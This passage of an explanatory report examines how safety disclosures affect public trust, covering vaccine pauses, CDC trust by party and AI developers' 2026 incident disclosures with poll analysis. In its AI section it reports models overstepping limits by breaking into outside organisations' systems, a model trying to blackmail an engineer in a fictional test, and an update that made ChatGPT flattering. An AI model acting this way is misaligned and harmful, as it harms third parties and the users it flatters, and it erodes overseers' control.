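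American vaccination rates peaked in mid-April and then fell, which critics of the Johnson & Johnson pause blamed on the FDA and CDC. The fall did coincide with the pause, but most people who were keen to be vaccinated had already had a shot by then, so the rate would have fallen soon anyway. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine had also made up only a small part of the supply. Its reputation never fully recovered, and people who would have preferred a single injection may have gone unvaccinated.

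Much less is known about whether the pauses increased trust in the agencies that ordered them. An Axios/Ipsos poll taken during the American pause found that a large majority thought it was the responsible thing to do. But people can approve of a decision without trusting the agency more, especially if they expected it to act that way. The poll had no earlier measurement for comparison, and it could not show what people would have thought if the agencies had kept quiet and a newspaper had found the cases a month later.

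The research of the time could not fill this gap. *Trust is the common denominator for COVID-19 vaccine acceptance* (Adhikari, Cheah and von Seidlein, 2022) reviewed 68 studies found in a search that ended on 12 May 2021. Of these, 61 measured how likely people were to have a vaccine, which the review treated as a stand-in for trust. Only a few included explicit questions about trust, and most used data collected in 2020, before the pauses. Willingness is a poor substitute for trust here, because a person who refused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because of what the CDC had told her about the clots was relying on the CDC's information.

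The pauses therefore show how an early warning loses trust more clearly than how it earns trust back. People lost trust mainly in the vaccine with the fault, and they went on accepting similar products when the authorities vouched for them. This roughly fits the earlier example of a cautious government, whose assurances people still believed because it had shown that it would warn them. In Britain after 1996, by contrast, an official assurance about one food gave people less reason to feel safe about another. The comparison is limited because BSE developed over ten years, while the pauses lasted days or weeks.

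### Broken promises about vaccines

The authorities communicated less carefully about the benefits of vaccines than about clots. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 vaccine-hesitant people in Germany. Almost 35% said official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, 11.8% said it had made them more open-minded, and the rest reported no change.

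The people who had become more sceptical mostly complained of claims that didn't match events, rather than of alarming news. Among those who had found the communication hard to understand, 37% said the main reason was that official claims had not matched what happened. Another 35% pointed to the claim that the vaccines were 90% effective, when they could see vaccinated people catching the virus. The figure had been accurate for the trials, but the Omicron variant later infected many vaccinated people. If officials had explained in early 2021 that protection might fade, or that a new variant might get around it, they would have had less to take back.

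The German researchers cite Anthony Fauci, then chief medical adviser to the US president, as an example of the same problem. He first said the pandemic would die down once 60% to 70% of people were immune, and later raised his estimate in steps to 85%. He explained that the earlier figures had partly reflected what he thought the public was ready to hear. Like the ministers who reassured people about beef, he had fitted his message to the reaction he wanted, and his explanation gave people reason to wonder which of his other figures he had adjusted.

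These answers are self-reports, collected between December 2022 and February 2023. People who distrusted vaccines by then may have blamed officials for an opinion they had formed earlier or taken from someone else. Some people who were once hesitant may also have been fully persuaded and no longer counted as hesitant, which would make official communication look worse than it was.

The respondents also did not clearly prefer the more candid message. They ranked four messages about a vaccine by how trustworthy they seemed. A message that gave both benefits and harms as numbers of people came first for 28.3%, and one that mentioned only the 90% effectiveness came first for 29.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet among people who felt they had lacked information, 42% chose detailed figures on side effects as what they had missed most. People may want to know that the figures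 exist and that nobody is hiding them, even if they don't find a message full of figures more convincing.

### American health agencies and party politics

In March 2020, 79% of Americans told Pew that public health officials such as those at the CDC were doing an excellent or good job of responding to the Covid-19 outbreak. By January 2022, only 50% said so. Almost all of the fall was among Republicans, whose approval dropped from 84% to 26%, while approval among Democrats dropped from 74% to 69%. Both groups had lived through the same vaccine pauses and changes in mask advice, so those events alone cannot explain the difference. Republican politicians and broadcasters had spent much of that time attacking the CDC.

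The share of Americans who told Gallup it was "extremely important" to vaccinate children fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. IPS Journal attributes this more to falling trust in institutions than to new scientific evidence. But by 2024 only 26% of Republicans and Republican leaners gave that answer, compared with 63% of Democrats and Democratic leaners, who had hardly changed since 2001. General distrust of institutions would not by itself produce such a gap, since Democrats have many complaints about institutions too.

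The pattern changed after 2024. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, became health secretary in February 2025. That June he dismissed every member of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, and in August the administration removed the CDC's director. In surveys by KFF, an American health research organisation, the share of people who trusted the CDC a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable information about vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to 47% in January 2026. Many of those who lost trust this time were Democrats, and trust among Republicans did not rise enough to offset the loss.

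Party politics explains less of the recent distrust than of the fall during the pandemic. In KFF's January 2026 poll, about 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans trusted the CDC. If everyone had trusted it as much as Democrats did, the national figure would still have been only about 55%. In January 2022, the parties were 43 points apart on Pew's question about performance, and raising everyone to the Democrats' level would have lifted the national figure from 50% to 69%. The two calculations are only roughly comparable because KFF asked about trust rather than performance, but the difference between them is large.

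Some of the Democrats who changed their minds were probably reacting to the president's party. Others may have noticed that the agency had become less reliable, which would make their loss of trust sensible. The University of Copenhagen's experiment with the CDC's text on vaccines and autism helps separate these reactions, because the new text reduced trust even though participants' politics did not determine which text they read. The text itself therefore lowered trust, and a change of president would not be enough to restore that trust if the text stayed the same.

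## AI developers in 2025 and 2026: what they disclosed and how trust moved

AI developers disclosed problems with their own models before the public knew of any model attacking an outsider. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, though users had complained first. In May, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test. More serious news came in the summer of 2026, when the public learned that models had broken into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

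Several companies then made disclosures within eleven weeks, some voluntarily and some because a victim or journalist had spoken first. It is hard to compare how self-disclosure and exposure affected trust because pollsters seldom asked the same people, or even the same questions, before and after the news.

### Who spoke first

The table lists the main disclosures of 2026. OpenAI described the first incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and Anthropic announced its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of the other information comes from news agencies, including Reuters, Anadolu Agency and the Associated Press. A *late disclosure* is one the sponsor made itself, weeks or months after the event.

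| Date | What was disclosed | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reported a breach of its systems | Exposure, by the victim |
| From 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and later said so | Reply to an exposure |
| 30 July | Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April | Late disclosure |
| 18 August | OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks | Self-disclosure |
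| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the Hugging Face attack | Reply to an exposure |
| 31 August | Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training | Self-disclosure |
| About 9 September | Anthropic reported a fourth break-in | Self-disclosure |
| 10 September | OpenAI told Australia about an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme | Late disclosure |
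| September | Google confirmed an incident after a press report | Exposure, by journalists |
| By 25 September | OpenAI said its agents had probed US government websites that summer, and paused training of its latest models | Late disclosure of the probing, self-disclosure of the pause |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October | Exposure, by journalists |

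The Hugging Face case is harder to classify than the table suggests. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, which The Straits Times republished from Reuters, says neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew about the break-in at first. Hugging Face made it public, but OpenAI then confirmed the most damaging part, that its own agents were probably responsible. A company that cared only about its reputation might have kept quiet and hoped nobody would trace the attack.

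Anthropic apparently went public before any of its three victims did, but two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when victims and journalists already had a reason to look for similar break-ins. The dates don't show why it did so. A suspicious reader might conclude that Anthropic wanted to speak before somebody exposed it, while a more trusting one might think the company had checked its old tests after seeing what happened at OpenAI.

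OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident in August, so it waited between ten days and about six weeks before telling the Australian government. Officials who hear early can limit the damage, but the public cannot react until it sees the report.

The pauses could have raised trust because they delayed developers' work and cost them money, whereas a careless company would rather publish a reassuring statement. But they also signalled that the companies considered the danger serious, and outsiders could not check that training had really stopped. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. White and Eiser's participants rewarded this kind of caution even more than openness. Because the public learned of the decision from a newspaper, OpenAI may have received less credit than if it had announced the decision itself.

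Companies disclosed much less about their standing policies. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reviewed 1,002 of the largest US-based companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, on nine AI issues such as board oversight, preventing harm and the effect on jobs. Nearly half disclosed nothing on any of the issues, and only 10% had published a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation. Only the software company Salesforce covered all nine, which means Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Some of the issues, such as retraining employees, have little to do with safety, so a low score does not show that a developer is secretive about dangerous models.

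### What the polls found before and after the summer

Americans' views of AI were getting worse before Hugging Face reported its breach. In March 2026, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) described views as souring and trust as low. In the university's polling record (Quinnipiac University, 2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

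The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 in late February and early March. Of these, 31% said AI made them angry, up from 22% a year earlier, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. In Laughlin's data, trust in the leading AI brands had also been falling for six months by April.

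Gallup asks Americans each year how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on Gallup's research with Bentley University, found that 27% trusted them a lot or some, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The question covers any business that uses AI, so respondents may have been thinking of a bank's chatbot or an employer's hiring software rather than a developer such as OpenAI.

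The Reuters/Ipsos polls were taken closer to the disclosures. The Straits Times reports that 39% of adults in a poll ending on 20 September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. It was the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. They also found that fear of losing control of AI was about as common in October 2026 as in August 2025.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Did the summer's disclosures come in between? |
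|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce jobs (Quinnipiac University) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 | No |
| AI makes me angry, ages 14–29 (The 74) | 22%, April 2025 | 31%, February–March 2026 | No |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 | Uncertain |
| AI has a negative effect on society (The Straits Times) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Only the later ones |
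| Fear of losing control of AI (Reuters/Ipsos) | August 2025 | About the same, October 2026 | Yes |

Fear of losing control of AI was no more common after people had heard of several models escaping their developers' control, which counts against the idea that the incidents caused great alarm. Many people may have been worried already. When YouGov polled Americans in December 2025, 77% were concerned that AI could threaten humanity. The incidents may also have alarmed some people while the companies' admissions and pauses reassured others.

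The August poll came after Hugging Face's report and probably after Anthropic's first admission, so its 36% already included most of the immediate reaction. The rise from 36% to 39% therefore leaves most of that reaction out. Comparing the August figure with the readings from March to June would better show how people responded to those disclosures.

In the September poll, 73% of people said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. This is a judgement about the companies' care, one of the three judgements behind trust, but a single result cannot show whether the disclosures changed it. A person can also think that OpenAI did far too little to prevent the attack and still trust it more for admitting responsibility. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults taken the same week, also found that people doubted AI companies would manage the technology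 responsibly on their own.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. The negative share was 18 points higher than in the September poll, but the two results are not directly comparable because half of the September respondents chose neither a positive nor a negative effect, while nearly everyone in October picked a side.

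| Answer | Reuters/Ipsos, September | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, or bad for society | 39% | 57% |
| Positive, or good for society | 11% | 42% |
| Neither answer | 50% | about 1% |

If opinion had not changed between the two polls, about 31 of the 50 undecided points would have gone to "good" and 18 to "bad". That would mean many undecided people lean towards "good" when a pollster presses them for an answer.

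In the October poll, 73% of people rated the risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems as high, more than for any other risk. The figure was 65% for the loss of many jobs and 33% for human extinction. This would fit with the summer's news having reached the public, but it is only suggestive because there are no earlier answers to the same question for comparison.

The November surveys by Pew and YouGov came after all the disclosures in the table, so they show how much people still trusted the leaders of technology and AI companies. Pollsters would need answers to the same questions from before July to measure how much trust the companies had lost. Pew's better-known series measures worry about AI rather than trust. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than half of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited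 about AI in daily life, compared with 37% in 2021, but most of those five years passed before any AI company had a break-in to disclose.

### Whether a three-point rise is real

Even the small rise from 36% to 39% may not have happened. Each poll surveyed a sample of the public, and another sample taken on the same day would have given a slightly different result. The *standard error* measures how much the result typically varies from sample to sample. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

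The September poll had 1,277 respondents. Suppose both polls had about 1,280. The standard error is then 1.34 points for the August result and 1.36 for the September one. The error in the change combines both:

√(1.34² + 1.36²) = 1.91 points

A change of three points is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If opinion had not moved at all, two such polls would still differ by at least that much about 12% of the time. Researchers usually look for a change of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 6.7.

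Rounding adds to the uncertainty. The published 36% could be anything from 35.5% to 36.5%, and the 39% anything from 38.5% to 39.5%, so the measured change could be anywhere from two to four points, or roughly one to two standard errors.

The August sample may also have been smaller. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 adults for Reuters between 21 and 24 August and published a margin of error of 2.9 points, slightly more than the simple formula gives. If the 36% came from that poll, the change is about 1.5 standard errors.

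Calling September's result the highest since March makes it sound more impressive than it is. If Reuters and Ipsos had asked the question five times and opinion had not changed, the latest result would still be the highest about one time in five.

None of this shows that opinion was stable. Comparing two polls of 1,280 people each gives an 80% chance of detecting a 5.4-point change, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. To detect a three-point change as reliably, each poll would need about 4,100 people. A series of ordinary polls could easily miss a moderate loss of trust after a disclosure.

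Changes within one group are even harder to detect. The August poll's margin of error for Republicans was 5.6 points, so a change in their views between two such polls would have to be about eight points to be detectable. The ten-point fall in trust that Gallup found among young adults looks real, because it would be about two standard errors even if each year's survey included only 150 of them.

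### Jobs, data centres and the election

If trust did fall in 2026, several things other than safety disclosures could have caused it. The strongest candidate is the fear of losing work. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while their trust in businesses fell by ten points. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that over two years, the share of under-30s who expected AI to take away jobs rose from 61% to 73%, while the share among people aged 65 and over rose by only five points, to 63%.

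Some of this fear comes from real or perceived personal experience. In a survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, 3% said they had lost a job because of AI and 24% said they knew somebody who had (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*). A young person whose friend has been replaced by software may stop trusting AI companies without having heard of Hugging Face. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that opinions did not closely follow age or party. But the connection might run the other way, since people who already dislike AI companies may be quicker to believe that their products will take jobs.

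Fear of unemployment explains less of the demand to slow AI down than concerns about privacy or safety do. When Just Capital surveyed 1,000 adults on 18 August, 72% supported pausing or slowing development so that developers could evaluate each model more carefully. Of these supporters, 21% most wanted companies to address data privacy and security, 20% chose safety, loss of control or harm, and 10% chose job losses. The question described the pause as a way to evaluate models, which may have made people think about safety. Still, the answers make it unlikely that people raise safety only because they fear losing their jobs.

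Data centres have given people a more local reason for opposition. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* found that only 27% of Americans agreed in May that data centres would contribute significantly to growth and jobs in their community. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, about two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed building them nearby. In the May survey of voters published by Veleonis, half mentioned electricity, water or other environmental concerns, and a third would oppose a local project whatever its details. These answers measure acceptance rather than trust, but data centres may still affect trust, because a resident who thinks a company has misled her about her electricity bill has a reason to doubt what it tells her about its models.

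The midterm elections of 3 November gave politicians a reason to talk about all of these complaints. The Straits Times mentions calls for federal action from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump. Campaigning intensified during the same weeks as the disclosures, so a September poll recorded the reaction to both.

The companies' own predictions were also in the news. Shortly before the September poll, a researcher left Anthropic because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity, and leading developers called for a slowdown. In the poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about those calls. Incident reports and predictions of disaster can both frighten people, but only incident reports give them evidence about how a company behaved. If the predictions caused the September rise, we would learn little from it about how people respond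 to admitted faults.

Quinnipiac and Gallup had recorded a marked change in public mood by March, so the break-ins announced in July cannot have started it. The break-ins could have made it worse, but the polls are too few and too different to show by how much.

### Altman and Amodei

Comparing companies might avoid some of these problems, because the economy and the election affected all of them. The victim of OpenAI's first incident made it public, while Anthropic announced its own. If candour earns trust, one might expect Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to have done better than OpenAI and Sam Altman.

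Two polls that seem to show the opposite surveyed different groups, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. Amodei led Altman in polling firm co/efficient's May survey of voters but trailed him in Generation Lab's August poll of young adults. Reading these results as a change over time would suggest that Anthropic lost trust by confessing and that OpenAI gained it by attacking Hugging Face.

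| | co/efficient | Generation Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2–4 May 2026 | Published in mid-August 2026 |
| Respondents | 1,566 registered voters | 1,088 adults aged 18 to 34 |
| What it measured | General opinion of each executive | Trust to act responsibly on AI |
| Altman | 51 points more negative than positive | 69% distrusted him |
| Amodei | 33 points more negative than positive | About 76% distrusted him |

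Wilkins reports that 69% of young adults distrusted Altman, and TechSpot reports that 31% trusted him, the second-highest share among the nine executives. These figures add up to 100%, so Gizmodo's figure of about 75% distrust, which would leave almost no difference between the two men, is probably a mistake.

The seven-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but it has other possible explanations. The samples differed, so young adults may have preferred Altman in May as well. The questions also differed, and a voter can dislike Altman while thinking he would act responsibly on AI. Some of the young adults may also have answered before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. TechSpot mentions that OpenAI had responded to the hacking by slowing a release, which might have impressed people, but the poll did not ask about it.

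Name recognition may explain the whole difference. Many respondents had probably never heard of Amodei. If they had to choose between "trust" and "don't trust", they might well choose "don't trust" for a stranger who runs an AI company. The invented numbers below show how this could reproduce the published results.

| | Well-known executive | Little-known executive |
|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents who know him | 95% | 25% |
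| Distrust among those who know him | 68% | 50% |
| Distrust among those who do not | 85% | 85% |
| Distrust in the published result | 69% | 76% |

In this example, people who know both men trust the second one considerably more, yet he appears less trusted in the poll.

Party politics also affects comparisons between companies. In May, John Gerzema, the head of the polling company Harris, said that AI firms other than Anthropic had "shifted to the right" (Axios, 2026). A Republican and a Democrat might therefore rank the companies differently after reading the same incident reports. Party does not fully explain these preferences, however, since young Americans lean towards the Democrats and one might have expected them to prefer Amodei.

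In 2026, long familiarity with a brand seems to have mattered more to public trust than anything a company said about safety. In the May survey, positive views of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft outweighed negative ones by an average of 20 points, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all had negative scores. When asked which company they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none of the eight or were unsure. Google led with 10%, but people know it for its search engine and maps, so its lead does not show that they had compared the companies' safety records.

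A fairer test would use the same question about each company before and after a disclosure, and would separate people who had heard of the company from those who had not. This would need much larger polls. In Laughlin's data, 73% of adults had no opinion of Anthropic, so a poll of 1,280 people would include only about 350 who had one. The share of that group who trust the company would have to change by about seven or eight points between two polls to rule out chance. Larger polls would still not separate the effect of candour from the effect of the incidents' seriousness, because OpenAI and Anthropic had different things to admit.

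### Experiments on AI and safety warnings

An experiment could solve this problem by describing the same incident to all participants and varying only who disclosed it. Some would read that the developer reported the break-in, others that the victim did, and others that a journalist found it after the developer kept quiet. No published experiment appears to have done this for an AI developer, although researchers have used similar methods for nuclear plants and vaccines.

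Such an experiment would not be difficult or expensive. Kerr and colleagues found that balanced information about a nuclear plant raised the perceived trustworthiness of its producers by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation of answers were about 1.4 points, detecting an effect of that size reliably would take roughly 400 people for each version of the story. Three versions would take about 1,200 people, fewer than Reuters and Ipsos surveyed in September.

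In Just Capital's August survey, 55% of respondents said that a slowdown in AI development would increase their trust in AI models, as did 72% of those who used AI every day. These figures suggest that a published pause could help a developer, but they are predictions about a hypothetical event, and in the Dutch surveys after Chernobyl, people were poor judges of how much their attitudes had changed. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on the day of Just Capital's survey. By surveying the same people again, Just Capital could find out whether those who heard about the pause came to trust the models more, as they had predicted.

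The closest experimental work concerns warnings about a chatbot's answers. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built a browser tool that uses a second AI model, by default from a different company than the chatbot's, to check each reply for fourteen kinds of problem, such as overconfidence, flattery and invented facts. When it finds a problem, the tool places a small notice under the reply, which users can click to see an explanation and the suspect passage.

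Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the tool for two weeks during their ordinary work and conversations. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the possible harms of AI. They came to see the chatbots' answers as less correct, but their overall trust did not fall, and they did not clearly change how they used chatbots.

People may have already expected some mistakes and had other reasons to trust the chatbot, such as its usefulness. A tool that points out errors may also make the chatbot safer to rely on, because users know which answers to check. This second explanation resembles the argument for outside control, since the warnings came from an independent tool rather than the company that made the chatbot.

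The study was too small to show that trust stayed the same. With 45 people, comparing each person's answers before and after is likely to detect only changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the effects of candour in the vaccine and nuclear experiments were often smaller. The participants were also frequent users, who probably trusted chatbots more than most people do.

The warnings dealt with everyday faults, such as invented facts, that users could check for themselves and judge how much they mattered. When a developer reports that its agents have broken into another company, users cannot check the report or judge how serious the incident was, because they have no access to the logs. The study therefore measured reliance on a product, and people might react quite differently to a company's admission that it had lost control of one.

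## How the path of trust in AI compares with the earlier cases

The polls of 2026 are too few to show where trust in AI developers is heading, so some commentators have looked to the history of other technologies for a forecast. IPS Journal argues that AI is following genetically modified (GM) food and vaccines, which most people trusted at first but many later came to distrust. On this account, most people cannot assess a clinical trial or a language model, so they judge a technology by whether it seems safe and useful, and by whether they trust the companies that sell it and the government that regulates it. Many vaccine sceptics believe that drug companies put profit before safety, that regulators serve the industry and that nobody reports side effects honestly. The article argues that similar suspicions are growing around AI, and that distrust can end a technology once a crisis comes,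 as when Germany closed its nuclear plants after Fukushima.

The forecast is only as good as the resemblance between the cases.

| | Nuclear power | British food safety | Vaccines | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust at the start | High: in 1956, 69% of Americans had no fear of a local plant | Unknown: no comparable survey before 1996 | High: in March 2020, 79% of Americans approved of health officials' work | Low |
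| Who warned first | Critics and dissenting experts | Government scientists, though ministers stressed the reassuring part | Doctors and regulators | Outside researchers and the developers' own leaders |
| Visible harm when the news came out | None proven at Three Mile Island; a mass evacuation at Fukushima | Ten people with a fatal disease | Six clotting cases in nearly seven million US doses | Break-ins at several organisations |
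| Can people opt out? | Not if they live near a plant | Of beef, but not of food | Mostly | Of chatbots, but not of an attack on their hospital |
| Were promoter and regulator separate? | Not until 1975 in the US and 2012 in Japan | Not until 2000 | Partly: health agencies also encouraged people to have vaccines | The US has no dedicated federal regulator |
| Did trust recover? | Support mostly returned within a year of Three Mile Island, then stayed low for decades | Confidence in the new regulator stayed at about 60% | Other vaccines hardly suffered from the 2021 pauses, but trust in the CDC fell later | Too early to tell |

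### A low starting point

Unlike nuclear power and vaccines, AI companies did not start with a good deal of public trust. According to Laughlin, ten leading AI brands had an average net trust of about 6 points among Americans in January 2025. The average rose to 12 by October and fell back to 8.5 by April 2026. Morning Consult also ranks 198 kinds of product and service by the share of people familiar with their brands who distrust them. Tobacco was the most distrusted, and AI ranked tenth, just ahead of social media.

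Some of this distrust probably came from social media. In March and April 2026, 38% of Americans trusted Meta AI and the same share trusted Google's Gemini, but 30% distrusted Meta AI, twice the share that distrusted Gemini. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and people angry about those have a reason to distrust its chatbot before they try it. The News International lists a $17 billion settlement by Meta among the causes of growing anger at technology companies. The gap may also reflect the quality of the two products. If distrust of social media did spread to AI, the case resembles that of GM food in Britain, which reached the shops while people were still angry about BSE.

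Low initial trust also makes polls harder to interpret after an accident. In the earlier worked example, one accident cut a resident's trust from 0.70 to 0.32. A neighbour who shares her beliefs about accidents but starts at 0.20 would drop to about 0.05. His trust would fall by only 15 points, compared with her 38, even though both drew the same lesson from the accident. A small fall in trust after an AI incident would therefore not prove that people had taken it lightly.

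### Leaders who warn about their own product

The sponsors of nuclear power and British beef reassured the public, whereas several AI leaders have warned that their technology could become uncontrollable and have asked for steps to slow it down. These warnings may seem candid, since executives seldom frighten their own customers. They can also seem self-serving, because a product that might outsmart humanity sounds very valuable to investors, and strict rules could burden smaller competitors.

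Pollsters have not asked people which of these they believe. In Laughlin's survey, only 12% of Americans agreed that the leaders of AI companies were generally credible and trustworthy. Despite all the warnings, a third agreed that the companies dismissed or played down legitimate concerns about AI's risks. These people may have been thinking of other risks. More respondents connected AI companies with misinformation (39%) than with a real risk of ending human civilization (20%). A leader who talks mostly about extinction may therefore seem to be avoiding the subject that worries people more.

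Politics probably matters too. The Pulse of NH reports that President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In the October poll it describes, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction.

A warning should raise trust only if candid leaders are more likely to give it than self-promoting ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a leader is candid, and that 60% of candid leaders and 60% of self-promoting ones would warn the public. Hearing him give a warning should then leave her estimate at 30%. If she also thinks that 30% of candid leaders would pause a profitable project, but only 5% of self-promoting ones would, a pause she could verify should raise her estimate to 72%.

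Early warnings may still protect a company later. British ministers lost public trust in 1996 because they had sounded so sure that beef was safe, and it would be hard to accuse an AI leader who predicted trouble of the same overconfidence. But the public could make a worse accusation, that he built a system he believed might kill people.

### Distrust without lost customers

British shoppers could show their distrust of beef or GM food by buying something else. By contrast, Americans became more critical of AI while using it more between Quinnipiac University's polls of April 2025 and March 2026.

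| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |

Trust in the information AI produces hardly changed. In the later poll, 21% thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time. Many people evidently use chatbots for tasks where a mistake does little harm or is easy to spot. People also still take prescription medicines, which rank two places above AI in Morning Consult's list of distrusted products.

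Someone who stops using a chatbot gives up its benefits without making the technology noticeably safer. In the October poll, 50% of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, compared with 42% who thought it was good for society. People give up much less by voting against a data centre, so distrust may affect elections and planning disputes before it affects sales.

The midterm elections gave some support to this idea. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November and favoured new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 21 measures in Ohio, where some towns approved outright bans and others banned only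 data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) links these votes to opinions about AI. In the network's exit polls, people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one.

But the votes are a poor measure of trust in developers. When Quinnipiac University asked opponents of a local data centre why they opposed it, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Distrust of AI companies was not an option, so the poll cannot show how many would have chosen it. Votes also tend to happen where there is already a dispute, so 40 out of 41 exaggerates how united the country is.

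The votes may not hurt the industry much either. More than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three developments, according to Tom's Hardware (*AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*). Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal expected some projects to move to other states (*How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). According to National Law Review, limits on new building will probably make existing data centres more valuable, which would benefit companies that already have them.

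Trust in AI has also begun to divide by party, as trust in American health officials did during the pandemic. In Laughlin's data, average net trust in the leading brands fell among Democrats from more than 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, but stayed near 18 among Republicans. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) found OpenAI's reputation 12 points higher among Republicans than Democrats, compared with a one-point difference in 2024. IPS Journal argues that people who lose trust in government turn to the groups they identify with. The party split is the best evidence for its comparison of AI with vaccines. If the split lasts, the same incident report may raise trust in one party and lower it in the other.

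### Rising trust in other countries

American opinion is a poor guide to opinion in other countries. Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, and Laughlin reports how that trust changed in 15 of them over the year to April 2026. The table shows net trust in points.

| Country | ChatGPT, 2026 | Change in ChatGPT | Change in Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 72.5 | +9.9 | +22.3 |
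| Brazil | 55.5 | +8.2 | +29.3 |
| South Korea | 47.1 | +4.9 | +26.2 |
| Germany | 21.8 | +4.5 | +9.6 |
| United States | 18.0 | −1.4 | +6.0 |
| United Kingdom | 11.2 | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| Sweden | 10.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 |
| Australia | 6.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Canada | 3.0 | −3.1 | +0.5 |

Laughlin oversimplifies in concluding that distrust is almost entirely a problem of the English-speaking developed world. Trust in ChatGPT fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia, but it rose in Britain, and trust in Gemini rose in all 15 countries. People in Sweden, the Netherlands and Russia trusted ChatGPT less than Americans did.

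Net trust can also rise because more people have heard of a brand. Suppose 60% of those who know a chatbot trust it and 20% distrust it. If the share who know it grows from 30% to 50%, its net trust rises from 12 to 20 points, even though nobody who already knew it has changed their mind. This may explain part of Gemini's large gains in Brazil and South Korea. People in different countries also use answer scales differently, so changes within a country are safer to compare than levels between countries. The data end in April 2026, before the public had heard of any break-ins, and cover trust in brands rather than opinions of how their developers behave.

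IPS Journal attributes the difference between countries partly to trust in government. At least half of people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States. Sweden's low score for ChatGPT does not fit this explanation, and neither does Japan. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, Japanese people trusted their government to regulate AI about as little as Americans did. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini each gained about 15.5 points in their share of Japanese users in a year, and trust in both rose.

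### Civil aviation, a case of lasting acceptance

Nuclear power, GM food and vaccines became standard examples because the public turned against them, or seemed to. Anyone who compares AI only with such cases is likely to predict that people will turn against AI too. Civil aviation is a useful addition because its fatal accidents are highly visible, yet most people still fly.

Disclosure in aviation is routine. American pilots report minor incidents through a confidential system, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and aircraft. In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. The NTSB found that bolts had been missing, according to Scripps News, so passengers did not have to rely on Boeing or the airline to learn the cause.

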